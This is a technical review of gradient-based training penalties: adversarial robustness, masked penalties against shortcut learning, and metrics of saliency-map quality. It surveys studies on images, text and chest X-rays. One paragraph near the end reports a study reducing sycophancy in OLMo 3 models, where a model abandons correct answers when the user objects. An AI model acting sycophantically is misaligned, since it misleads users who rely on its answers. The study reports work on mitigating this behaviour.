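In AutoAttack, as Croce and Hein designed it, an image counts as robust only if it withstands every attack, so a network's combined accuracy can be no higher than its lowest accuracy under any single attack. That limit is 19.4% for DeepDefense and 27.9% for adversarial training, although Lin and colleagues emphasize that DeepDefense did better under most attacks. FAB provides no useful evidence, because even the undefended network kept 98.0% accuracy under it. The adversarially trained network also did better under APGD than under PGD, which is normally the weaker attack, so the attacks may have had different settings.

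A second experiment, on small greyscale images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), gives clearer signs of masking. DeepDefense kept 93.1% accuracy under PGD but only 47.9% under the black-box Square Attack, although the two attacks added similar amounts of noise to the images. The adversarially trained network kept 60.7% and 64.1%, respectively. These results do not establish that DeepDefense makes a network more robust than adversarial training does.

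### What the reversed experiments show about cause

The results of Ganz and colleagues and of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show that training for a particular gradient direction can cause robustness, even if the network never trains on attacked images. They do not show that the gradient's meaningful appearance is the cause, because changing the direction can also shorten the gradient relative to the margin or make the loss less curved. The change in direction may also protect the network mainly by removing its sensitivity to changes that do not occur in real images, as the off-manifold account predicts.

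Gradients that look meaningful aren't enough to make a network robust. Adding the shared term that Srinivas and Fleuret described could give a vulnerable network saliency maps that clearly show each object, but every adversarial example that fooled the original network would still fool it.

The same target can also affect networks very differently. With class-mean targets, the residual network reached 47.3% accuracy under Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10, but a vision transformer reached only 13.7%, and 0.2% under max-norm attacks. With score-based targets, the transformer reached 61.0% under Euclidean attacks and 22.1% under max-norm attacks.

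These studies also did not establish which gradients people find meaningful. Noack and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and Ganz and colleagues judged the images produced by following the gradients. Making an edge map requires no knowledge of the object, and the map highlights a fence behind a dog as readily as the dog. To isolate the effect of meaning, researchers would need to compare networks that have equal clean accuracy and equal ratios of margin to gradient length, but whose gradients people rate differently.

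## Experiments with masks that mark irrelevant inputs

A person can tell a dog from the fence behind it and mark the fence as irrelevant, which an edge map cannot do. Masked penalties rely on such marks, and researchers have mainly used them to keep models from relying on shortcuts. They test the penalties on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### The loss term by term

Ross and colleagues minimized

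L + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/∂x_d)² + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where L is the cross-entropy, which rewards right answers. The middle term is the masked penalty. A_d is 1 if an annotator marked input d of this example as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Training adds up both terms over all the examples. The last term is weight decay, which discourages large parameters.

Suppose an image has one digit pixel and one patch pixel, and the derivatives in the penalty are 3 for the digit and 2 for the patch. If the annotator marks only the patch, the penalty is λ × 2² = 4λ. Without the mask, the penalty would be 13λ, of which 9λ would come from the digit.

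The sum of log-probabilities is −K times the quantity C in the certainty penalty, so this penalty is the certainty penalty restricted to the marked inputs. Ross and colleagues also tried the log-probability of the predicted class alone, which gave slightly less stable results.

They considered making the gradient large on relevant inputs instead. The gradient should be zero on irrelevant inputs, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be on relevant ones. Even there, a good model's gradient should often be small, because a confident prediction changes little when one pixel changes.

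A later comparison gives this choice some support. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested six methods on Fashion-MNIST images with planted corner squares. Test accuracy was 58.3% with normal training, 89.4% with the masked penalty, and 58.2% with a method that rewards attention to relevant regions. Oddly, the reward method gained 21 points when its masks were incomplete, so its failure may reflect unstable training more than a weakness of rewards in general.

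One could also delete the marked pixels from the training data. Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that this is simpler and more effective when the shortcut is known. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty because annotators make mistakes, and the model can't use a deleted pixel even if it turns out to matter.

### The 2017 tests

Ross and colleagues used a small ReLU network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and usually set λ to 1,000.

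Toy Color consists of 5 by 5 images in four colours. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true, so either rule is enough to classify every image. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the masks covered the corners, it learned the top-row rule, and at intermediate settings it used a mixture of the two.

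Switching rules took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included marked examples. Marking everything except the corners also reduced the training data needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 examples to fewer than 100. Marking the corners had the opposite effect on small training sets, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

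Iris-Cancer joins four measurements of iris flowers to 30 features of breast tumours, and either group of features predicts the label. Average test accuracy was 92% with the flower measurements in the test set and 81% without them. After training with the flower measurements marked as irrelevant, accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

Decoy MNIST adds a 4 by 4 grey patch to a random corner of each digit image. The patch's shade depends on the digit in training but is random in testing. The network had 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, it had 99.6% training accuracy but only 55% test accuracy. Marking the patches as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to its level on ordinary MNIST.

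The experiment on the fourth dataset, 20 Newsgroups, tested the explanations. A network distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. Its input gradients highlighted much the same words as LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Some of the words made sense, such as "church" for Christianity, but others, such as "edu" for atheism, did not. Computing a gradient took about half a millisecond, while LIME took 2.6 seconds, which would be far too slow to repeat for every example throughout training.

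Choosing λ is awkward because validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a network that uses the shortcut still does well on validation. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the cross-entropy and the masked penalty are about equal. A λ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one left the network guessing at random.

### Finding another explanation without annotations

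If nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, the gradients of one network can provide the mask for the next. Ross and colleagues call this procedure "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a network normally.
2. For each example, mark the inputs whose gradient is at least some fraction (often 0.67) of the largest gradient.
3. Train a new network with a masked penalty on those inputs.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the masks and repeat, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

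On Toy Color, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance because the masks covered both rules. On Decoy MNIST, the second network was already as accurate as a network trained on ordinary digits, though by the last iteration some predictions relied on the patches again. On Iris-Cancer, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On 20 Newsgroups, the most important words changed from one network to the next, and test accuracy was unstable.

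The procedure produces candidate networks, and an expert has to choose among them. It removed the planted shortcuts early because they were easier for the first network to learn than the intended cues. If a network learned the intended cue first, the next network might well use the shortcut.

### Flat at the training images, steep between them

A masked penalty can be zero on every training image while the network still depends on the shortcut. Suppose a patch has brightness t = 0 in one class and t = 1 in the other, and the network computes the score

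s(t) = 10(3t² − 2t³) − 5

The score's slope, 60t(1 − t), is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1, but the score rises from −5 to 5 between them. This raises the probability of the second class from 0.7% to 99.3%, so swapping the patch would reverse the prediction.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on points in a plane and penalized its gradient along the vertical axis, which was irrelevant. The decision boundary was close to vertical near every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened it, since a network with small weights can't bend as sharply.

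They also proved a related result for Gaussian processes, which fit smooth functions to data. Even if the derivative along the irrelevant input is zero at every training point, the fitted function can still change with that input, and the change becomes small only if the function is very smooth overall. Smoothing also weakens the response to relevant inputs, so the masked penalty may reduce accuracy.

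Their alternative is to change the marked inputs during training and require the right answer anyway:

ℓ(x) + α · max ℓ(x + m ⊙ δ), for ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ

Here m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and κ is the largest change allowed to a marked input. PGD-Ex uses PGD to search for the change that most increases the loss, so it is adversarial training restricted to the marked inputs. IBP-Ex computes an upper bound on the loss by tracking the range of values each unit can take. A third version averages the loss over random noise.

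The range κ has to be wide enough for the search to expose the shortcut. In the patch example, a change of 0.1 raises the score only from −5 to −4.72, so training would hardly penalize the shortcut. With κ = 1, the search can replace one class's patch with the other's.

These methods also do worse when there are many irrelevant inputs. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model in which D irrelevant inputs all equal the label, while the one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, that weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant inputs and 0.1 with 90.

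Heo and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They measured accuracy on the group of test images where the model does worst (worst-group accuracy) and average accuracy with each class weighted equally.

One dataset was a harder Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image gives away the label and the two halves randomly swap sides. Another contained photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves against a background that networks tend to exploit. The researchers replaced this background with a constant colour for testing. The third, ISIC, contained photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the cancerous ones.

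| Training | Decoy MNIST, average | Decoy MNIST, worst group | Plant, average | Plant, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.1% | 10.5% | 71.3% | 54.8% | 77.3% | 55.9% |
| Masked penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% | 72.4% | 68.2% | 76.4% | 60.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6% | 51.4% | 79.8% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 64.4% |
| PGD-Ex with masked penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 79.6% | 67.5% |

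The combination helped most on Decoy MNIST, where the two methods had complementary strengths. The masked penalty shrank the gradient on the decoy half to a median length of 0.0023, but it also made the gradient small on the digit. IBP-Ex left a gradient with a median length of 6.7 on the decoy half but a far larger one on the digit.

On ISIC, the masked penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%, a shift in errors that the averages don't show. Some loss on cancers is expected, because only benign lesions have patches, and a network that ignores patches can't use their absence as evidence of cancer. But part of the loss was avoidable, since PGD-Ex with the masked penalty had 69.6% accuracy on benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers.

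### Penalizing the worst gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the gradient penalty but extended it to a neighbourhood of each image. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), replaces the masked penalty with

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖₂, for ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model's output. It penalizes the largest masked gradient that the network can have after a change of size ε to the marked inputs. In the patch example, the slope is already 5.4 at t = 0.1, so a neighbourhood of that size is enough to expose the shortcut, even though the score has barely moved. The network could respond by flattening the score only that far. With ε = 0.5, the neighbourhoods of the two shades meet, so a penalty of zero would rule out any dependence on the patch.

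If the masked gradient never exceeds δ within the neighbourhood, changing the marked inputs by a distance r changes the output by at most δr. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature, which is not true in general. The bound δr doesn't need that assumption.

Finding the exact maximum is too hard for real networks, so the experiments used three approximations. Rand-R4 samples random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for the worst change with gradient steps. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound, which is always too high. As printed, the formulas for Rand-R4 and Cert-R4 measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the image, not how large it is, so they would miss a network that responds to the shortcut with a constant slope.

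| Training | Decoy MNIST, average | Decoy MNIST, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group | Plant, average | Plant, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.89% | 22.39% | 82.02% | 51.66% | 70.83% | 52.53% |
| Masked penalty | 92.22% | 85.43% | 72.53% | 63.00% | 74.53% | 64.80% |
| IBP-Ex with masked penalty | 93.07% | 88.05% | 83.33% | 70.91% | 76.48% | 75.97% |
| Rand-R4 | 93.29% | 88.92% | 87.28% | 78.15% | 67.23% | 66.45% |
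| Adv-R4 | 93.47% | 89.51% | 85.65% | 66.65% | 79.58% | 79.20% |
| Cert-R4 | 97.02% | 94.70% | 85.39% | 71.52% | 82.72% | 82.25% |

On ISIC, the original penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points but lowered average accuracy by 9.5. Rand-R4 raised worst-group accuracy by 26.5 points and average accuracy by 5.3. It did much worse on the plant images, where its average accuracy was the lowest of all the methods and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. Cert-R4 did best on Decoy MNIST and the plant images, but it is hard to use on large networks, and its accuracy dropped quickly when the number of layers changed.

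Ghitu and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained 18-layer residual network on a subset of ImageNet with masks. The original penalty lowered average accuracy from 99.10% to 95.53%, while Adv-R4 kept it at 99.10%. Adv-R4 increased the network's sensitivity to the object relative to the irrelevant regions.

### How much of the effect comes from the mask

The 9.5-point loss on ISIC is not typical. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, the same penalty lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points. On a related dataset, ISIC19, Friedrich and colleagues found overall accuracies of 88.4% without the penalty and 88.1% with it. They did not report worst-group accuracy, so they could have missed a gain on benign lesions without patches.

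A measurement by Ghitu and colleagues suggests why the loss was so large in their case. They calculated how much the gradient could vary as the inputs changed. The masked penalty reduced this range from 0.42 to 0.0017 on the marked parts of the ISIC images, but also from 0.45 to 0.002 on the rest. They concluded that the network was learning poorly from every part of the image.

Some of the improvement credited to the masked penalty may have come from weight decay, which Ghitu and colleagues didn't use in their normally trained baseline. When they first reduced the number of masks, they left weight decay at its tuned value, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used it, however few masks the method had. They suspected that in many earlier methods, weight decay either produced most of the improvement or was indispensable. Differences in weight decay can't explain the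 2017 results, because Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without masks.

Tao and Shokri are more sceptical about the penalty on small datasets, where they found it rarely did better than training on labels alone. In one experiment, they trained networks on 50 images of triangles to recognize which way each one pointed, then tested them on pentagons cut from triangles. Accuracy was 71.3% with labels alone and 59.6% with the gradient penalty. They suggest that the parameter gradients of the two loss terms can point in opposing directions and partly cancel. Their own method, which reached 83.3%, alternates between a step that fits the labels and a step that makes the network's internal features for the whole image resemble those for the relevant region alone.

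### Masked words

Words are discrete, so a text model's input gradient is the derivative with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. To test R4 on text, Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each test review, they put one of the two words, chosen at random, in a random position.

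They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify the reviews. Normal training gave 50.0% average accuracy and 0.1% in the worst group. The original penalty on the marked words raised these figures to 71.4% and 64.7%. Adv-R4, which repeatedly replaces each misleading word with whichever other misleading word produces the largest gradient, raised them to 86.8% and 83.0%. Worst-group accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points for the original penalty and 12 for Adv-R4.

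Text annotators often mark the words that justify a label rather than the irrelevant ones. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes the usual loss, which adds a penalty for any difference between the model's relevance map and the marked words. Unlike a masked penalty, this loss also trains the model to give weight to the marked words. *ER-Test* (2022) argues that models trained this way need testing on text unlike their training data, and proposes unseen datasets, contrast sets and functional tests.

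### Missing and faulty masks

Friedrich and colleagues tested the original penalty with masks of different quality. On Decoy MNIST, correct masks raised test accuracy by 19.9 points, masks that covered only part of the patch by 19.6, and arbitrary masks by 3.3. On the Fashion-MNIST version, the gains were 31.1, 24.2 and 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the position of the mask matters. By contrast, a competing method that penalizes a different kind of explanation gained 17.8 points on Decoy MNIST even with arbitrary masks, so its improvement depended little on what the annotators marked.

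With the original penalty, a few dozen masks were enough to keep the network from relying on the planted squares. The penalty also worked on a network that had already learned this shortcut over 50 epochs of training, although accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered.

Ghitu and colleagues found that the original penalty tolerated missing masks less well when they reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. Its worst-group accuracy then fell rapidly as masks were removed, while Cert-R4's stayed almost constant on Decoy MNIST until no masks were left. They report that R4 can work with masks on 20% of the training examples.

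They also damaged the masks in four ways. Enlarging the masks harmed R4 the most, because the penalty then covered relevant pixels, and shrinking them did little harm. Shifting the masks or moving them elsewhere also lowered accuracy, especially when the marked area was large. They advise making masks accurate before collecting more.

Drawing a mask costs more than giving a label. Tao and Shokri quote prices of 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box on it. Doing both costs four times as much as labeling alone, so boxes save money on annotation only if they reduce the number of images needed by more than a factor of four. Their method reduced it by a factor of between three and ten.

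A mask that marks one shortcut perfectly can still leave another in place. After penalizing the coloured patches in ISIC19, Friedrich and colleagues found that the network was using dark corners in the photographs. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) suggested that the cause of poor generalization is not always spatial. They found that training with masks improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but the improvement did not correspond closely to how far the saliency maps had moved towards the regions that experts marked.

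### Penalties on internal features

A penalty on a network's internal activations can address a shortcut that is hard to outline in pixels. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used one in November 2026. Let z be the activations at some layer, s the score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept. The simplest version of their penalty is

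λ · (∇_z s · v)²

averaged over the training examples. It shrinks the slope of the score along v and leaves all the other directions alone. If z were the image and v pointed along a single pixel, this would be a masked penalty on that pixel.

The experiment used pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the 2,066 training images, every land bird was on land and every water bird on water, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. The network was DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer. The vector v was the average difference in activations between the two backgrounds, computed from 64 birds each shown on both.

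The whole network, retrained without the penalty, had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Versions of the penalty at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. At a middle layer, they reached 85.9% to 93.8% and did better than methods that use the same kind of information to delete the background from the activations.

The paired images didn't need labels for the type of bird, but they included combinations of bird and background missing from the training set, so the penalty used information about the background that normal training lacked. This took far less annotation than masking every image, though someone still had to suspect that the background was a problem and make the pairs.

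Penalizing a fixed direction v has a weakness similar to that of penalizing the gradient at a single point. During training, the network came to encode the background in a different direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing v every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. With the encoder frozen, accuracy was about 90% when v was the average difference between backgrounds, and about 80% when v was the direction a linear classifier used to detect the background.

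The form of the penalty affected whether the network kept representing the background. The plain gradient penalty made the score insensitive to the background, but the background could still be read from the activations. Another version multiplies the score's slope by z · v, the amount of the concept present. The network can reduce that product by no longer representing the background, which it did in the experiment.

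The researchers then applied the penalties to detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead. When drains predicted the label perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for training on balanced data. Penalties based on images labelled for drains closed most of this gap.

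In another version, a language model inspected the image encoder's features and picked out those that seemed unrelated to the disease. Some penalties based on these features matched or exceeded 56.0% accuracy. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes that group's accuracy by four points.

They also tested the penalty on sycophancy, here a language model's tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects. Training the OLMo 3 model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies had made it more sycophantic, even though a language model judge flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic. Filtering the data barely helped. Penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its earlier level while the model still gained the other abilities from the training. The result held for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but only the version of the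 penalty that multiplies the slope by z · v worked well.

### Resistance to shortcuts and to small attacks

Ignoring a shortcut is different from resisting a small worst-case attack. Swapping a background can change thousands of pixels by large amounts without altering the object, whereas an attacker can change every pixel, including the object's, but only slightly.

Resistance to decoy patches may contribute little to resistance to adversarial attacks. For the linear classifier with 784 weights averaging 0.05, an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by 9.8. If a masked penalty removes the weights for the 64 pixels in the four corners where Decoy MNIST patches can appear, the classifier becomes completely insensitive to the patches, but the same attack still lowers its score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 720 = 9.0.

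Adversarial training can make networks rely more on shortcuts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared twenty adversarially trained residual networks with two normally trained ones on two datasets that separate objects from their usual backgrounds. Mismatched backgrounds reduced accuracy more in the adversarially trained networks than in the normally trained ones. One possible reason is that an attacker limited to small changes can't replace a whole background, so the background remains a reliable cue during adversarial training.

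None of these studies of masked penalties measured both worst-group accuracy and accuracy under an attack on the whole image. Ross and colleagues mentioned adversarial examples only as future work, and Heo and colleagues trained only against changes to the marked inputs. Ghitu and colleagues came closest by measuring how much the gradient could vary on both marked and unmarked pixels. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 had the highest worst-group accuracy and the most stable gradient on the patch, with a range of 0.93 compared with 4.4 for the original penalty. On the rest of the image, its gradient varied more than the original penalty's, with a range of 39.4 compared with 7.7. This could make the digit easier to attack, but Ghitu and colleagues did not test it.

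## Measurements of explanation quality

Worst-group accuracy can show whether a network relies on a shortcut, but it doesn't measure the quality of the network's saliency maps. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviews 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorts the tests into 41 groups. It distinguishes seven goals, of which three matter most for input gradients: plausibility, fidelity and continuity (stability under small changes to the input).

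### Three scores for a saliency map

Plausibility scores compare a map with an outline of the relevant object. One of them, Importance Mass, is the share of the map's total that lies inside the outline:

IM = (sum of |ξᵢ| inside the outline) / (sum of |ξᵢ| over the whole image)

where ξᵢ is the map's value at pixel i. Another is intersection over union (IoU). To compute it, a researcher can select the map's highest-valued pixels, taking as many as the outline contains. The score is the number of pixels in both the selection and the outline, divided by the number in either. Neither calculation involves running the network again, so a plausibility score alone can't show what the network relies on.

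Fidelity scores do require running the network again, on altered images. The Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) erases an image in n steps, once starting with the parts the map ranks highest and once starting with those it ranks lowest:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps of erasing the highest-ranked parts first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but with the lowest-ranked parts erased first. If the map is faithful, the answer should change early in the first case and late in the second. The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight.

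Stability scores compare the map of an image with the map of a slightly altered copy, for example by correlating the two maps or measuring the angle between them.

Plausibility and fidelity can give opposite verdicts. Suppose an image consists of a shoe's left half, its right half, the background and a coloured patch. The network relies only on the patch and changes its answer as soon as the patch is gone. One map gives the patch 70% of its total and the shoe 20%. Another gives the patch 5% and the shoe 85%. If each step erases one part, the scores are:

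| | Map that highlights the patch | Map that highlights the shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (IM) | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Fidelity (DDS) | 1.55 | −1.55 |

The map that highlights the patch is faithful but implausible. Its low plausibility is useful because it helps the user notice that the network relies on a shortcut. Training the network to produce the other map might only hide that reliance.

Looking at an explanation map isn't enough to tell whether the model and the map are sound. *Unifying VXAI* points out that a map centred on the object may mean that both are sound or that both are flawed. If the map highlights the background, either the model or the map is flawed.

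### Planted shortcuts, four objectives and six kinds of map

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Dembinsky and colleagues measured behaviour, plausibility and fidelity in the same networks. They pasted Fashion-MNIST clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to recognize the clothing. Each training set had 20,000 images and at most one kind of shortcut: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a background category associated with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One test set kept the training correlation, and another assigned the shortcuts at random.

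They trained an 18-layer residual network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) that had been pretrained on ImageNet. Each of four objectives added a term to the ordinary loss:

- Sufficiency trains the network to classify the object when the average background colour replaces everything else.
- Uncertainty hides the object and trains the network to give every class the same probability.
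- Invariance penalizes the share of the saliency map that lies outside the object.
- Alignment uses a cosine loss to make the map resemble the object's mask.

The first two objectives use the mask to alter the training images, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the input gradient. Invariance resembles the masked penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it penalizes the share of the gradient that lies outside the object instead of its absolute size. If the gradient has a total size of 1 on the object and 1 on the patch, half of it lies outside the object. Increasing the object's part to 9 reduces that share to a tenth, but the network remains just as sensitive to the patch.

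Without an added objective, stronger shortcuts raised accuracy on test images that kept the correlation and lowered it on those with random shortcuts, so the networks were using the shortcuts. The sufficiency objective raised accuracy on the random-shortcut images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the two gradient constraints raised it by at most 1.6 points. The researchers chose each objective's weight by its accuracy on these same test images, so the gains may be slightly too high.

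The benefits depended on the type of shortcut. Sufficiency worked best against the coloured squares and the strongly correlated backgrounds, which the mask can remove without touching the object. It helped less against a colour cast, which the mask can't remove because it also covers the object, and the gradient constraints were more competitive there. No objective helped noticeably when the training data had no shortcut, and Uncertainty rarely helped at all. Some of the gains came with lower accuracy on images that kept the shortcut, as expected of a network that has stopped using it.

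To test the change in behaviour more directly, the researchers showed the networks either the object alone or the shortcut alone, and subtracted accuracy on the shortcut from accuracy on the object. Sufficiency shifted this difference towards the object most reliably. However, the test favours Sufficiency because Sufficiency training included the same kind of object-only image. Its accuracy gain on complete images with random shortcuts is better evidence that it changed what the network relied on.

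The other objectives did better on plausibility. Invariance and Alignment increased Importance Mass by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency had a more modest effect. The researchers computed six kinds of map for each network. Improvement was clearest in the three based on gradients: plain saliency maps, SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image. It was weaker and less consistent in occlusion maps, LIME and SHAP, which measure how the output changes when parts of the image are removed. One would expect this pattern if training changed the gradient more than it changed the network's reliance on the object.

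Changes in fidelity did not reliably match changes in behaviour or plausibility. In the residual network, Invariance and Alignment sometimes raised DDS for the gradient-based maps, while Sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy on the random-shortcut images and increased reliance on the object, but DDS fell for all six kinds of map. The vision transformer started with lower scores in several settings and improved more often, though no objective was consistently best.

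The most puzzling case combined all four objectives on images with a 95% reliable coloured square. Accuracy with random shortcuts rose, the network relied more on the object, and the maps moved towards the object, but DDS fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the object more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The original maps could be highly faithful because they highlighted the square that the network was using.

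Part of the fall may come from the score itself. Suppose the network in the shoe example learns to use the shoe, and changes its answer only after losing both halves. Even a perfect ranking then leaves the answer unchanged after the first step, which carries the most weight, so the highest possible DDS falls from 1.55 to 0.55. A network that uses evidence spread over an object can therefore score lower than one that uses a small patch, even if both maps are as faithful as possible.

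The researchers acknowledge that planted shortcuts are simpler than natural ones and that all the gradient constraints acted on the plain saliency map. They combined the four objectives using the weight that had worked best for each one separately, so tuning the weights together might have given better results. They also question whether scores based on erasing pixels measure the right kind of fidelity for networks trained this way.

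Dembinsky and colleagues argue that constraining the gradient can still help when the target reflects the causes of the data. Their example is a study of crack detection by Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), which derived its target maps from the physical stress field around a crack's tip. They contrast these maps with masks that outline an object. An outline shows where the object is, but the useful evidence may occupy only part of it. The crack study supports their argument only indirectly, because it did not use the same shortcuts or networks.

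### Localization and generalization in chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues had already found that, in medical images, better placement of saliency maps does not always come with better generalization. They first ran a synthetic test in which networks had to tell one cross from two. A marker in a bottom corner indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in testing. A normally trained network learned the marker and ranked every test image the wrong way round. Penalties on the gradient outside the crosses moved the maps away from the marker and improved generalization, though training was unstable. Across all the methods in this test, networks with better-placed maps tended to generalize better.

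One exception was a network trained on images in which the pixels outside the crosses had been shuffled. It generalized well because its training images did not contain the marker, but its maps still highlighted the marker in ordinary test images. A network with implausible maps can therefore still generalize well.

The relationship between maps and generalization disappeared in real X-rays. One task was to detect enlarged hearts in images from two sources. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in testing 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the sources differed visibly. The other task was to detect pneumonia. It had a similar reversal between two X-ray views, and boxes marked the diseased areas.

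Viviano and colleagues measured generalization by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it (chance is 0.5). The table also gives the intersection over union (IoU) between the input-gradient map and the mask. Outside the mask, GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff instead penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for the original image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled.

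| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Original masked penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the heart images, training with shuffled pixels gave the best generalization but slightly worse localization than normal training. On the pneumonia images, GradMask had the best-placed maps but ranked patients no better than chance. ActDiff generalized best on those images, though its maps were slightly worse than those from normal training. The original masked penalty did not improve either task much, and it reduced AUC on the heart images.

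When the training data did not link the disease to the source or the view, normal training reached an AUC of 0.93 for hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. The two gradient penalties left these figures almost unchanged, but ActDiff lowered them to 0.63 and 0.60.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a filter learned from inside the mask may also respond to similar patterns outside it, and that a mask can't remove a misleading cue inside the marked area. They caution that their samples were small, the shifts between training and testing were large, and all the real data were medical. Their results are good evidence against using a saliency map as the only check on a network, but they don't show that localization and generalization are unrelated in other settings.

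Both studies concern training methods that use masks, including masked penalties. An unmasked penalty doesn't train the map to match an outline, so the results don't apply to it directly. The 2018 human study tested unmasked penalties, but its participants judged adversarial images rather than saliency maps.

### Do edge-like maps explain a decision?

Networks trained with an unmasked penalty often have saliency maps that show clear outlines. An edge detector also draws clear outlines and uses no trained network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests to tell whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

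- The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after.
- The label test trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorized them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain input gradients passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation produces crisp maps by discarding negative values during the backward pass, but it failed because those maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

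Maps that multiply the gradient by the image were harder to judge by eye. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because most of the visible structure came from the image itself. The signs of the values had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map was near zero, but a picture of absolute values does not show signs.

Input gradients can also show edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights from the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In a flat part of the image, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient varies and the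 edge becomes visible even if the weights are random.

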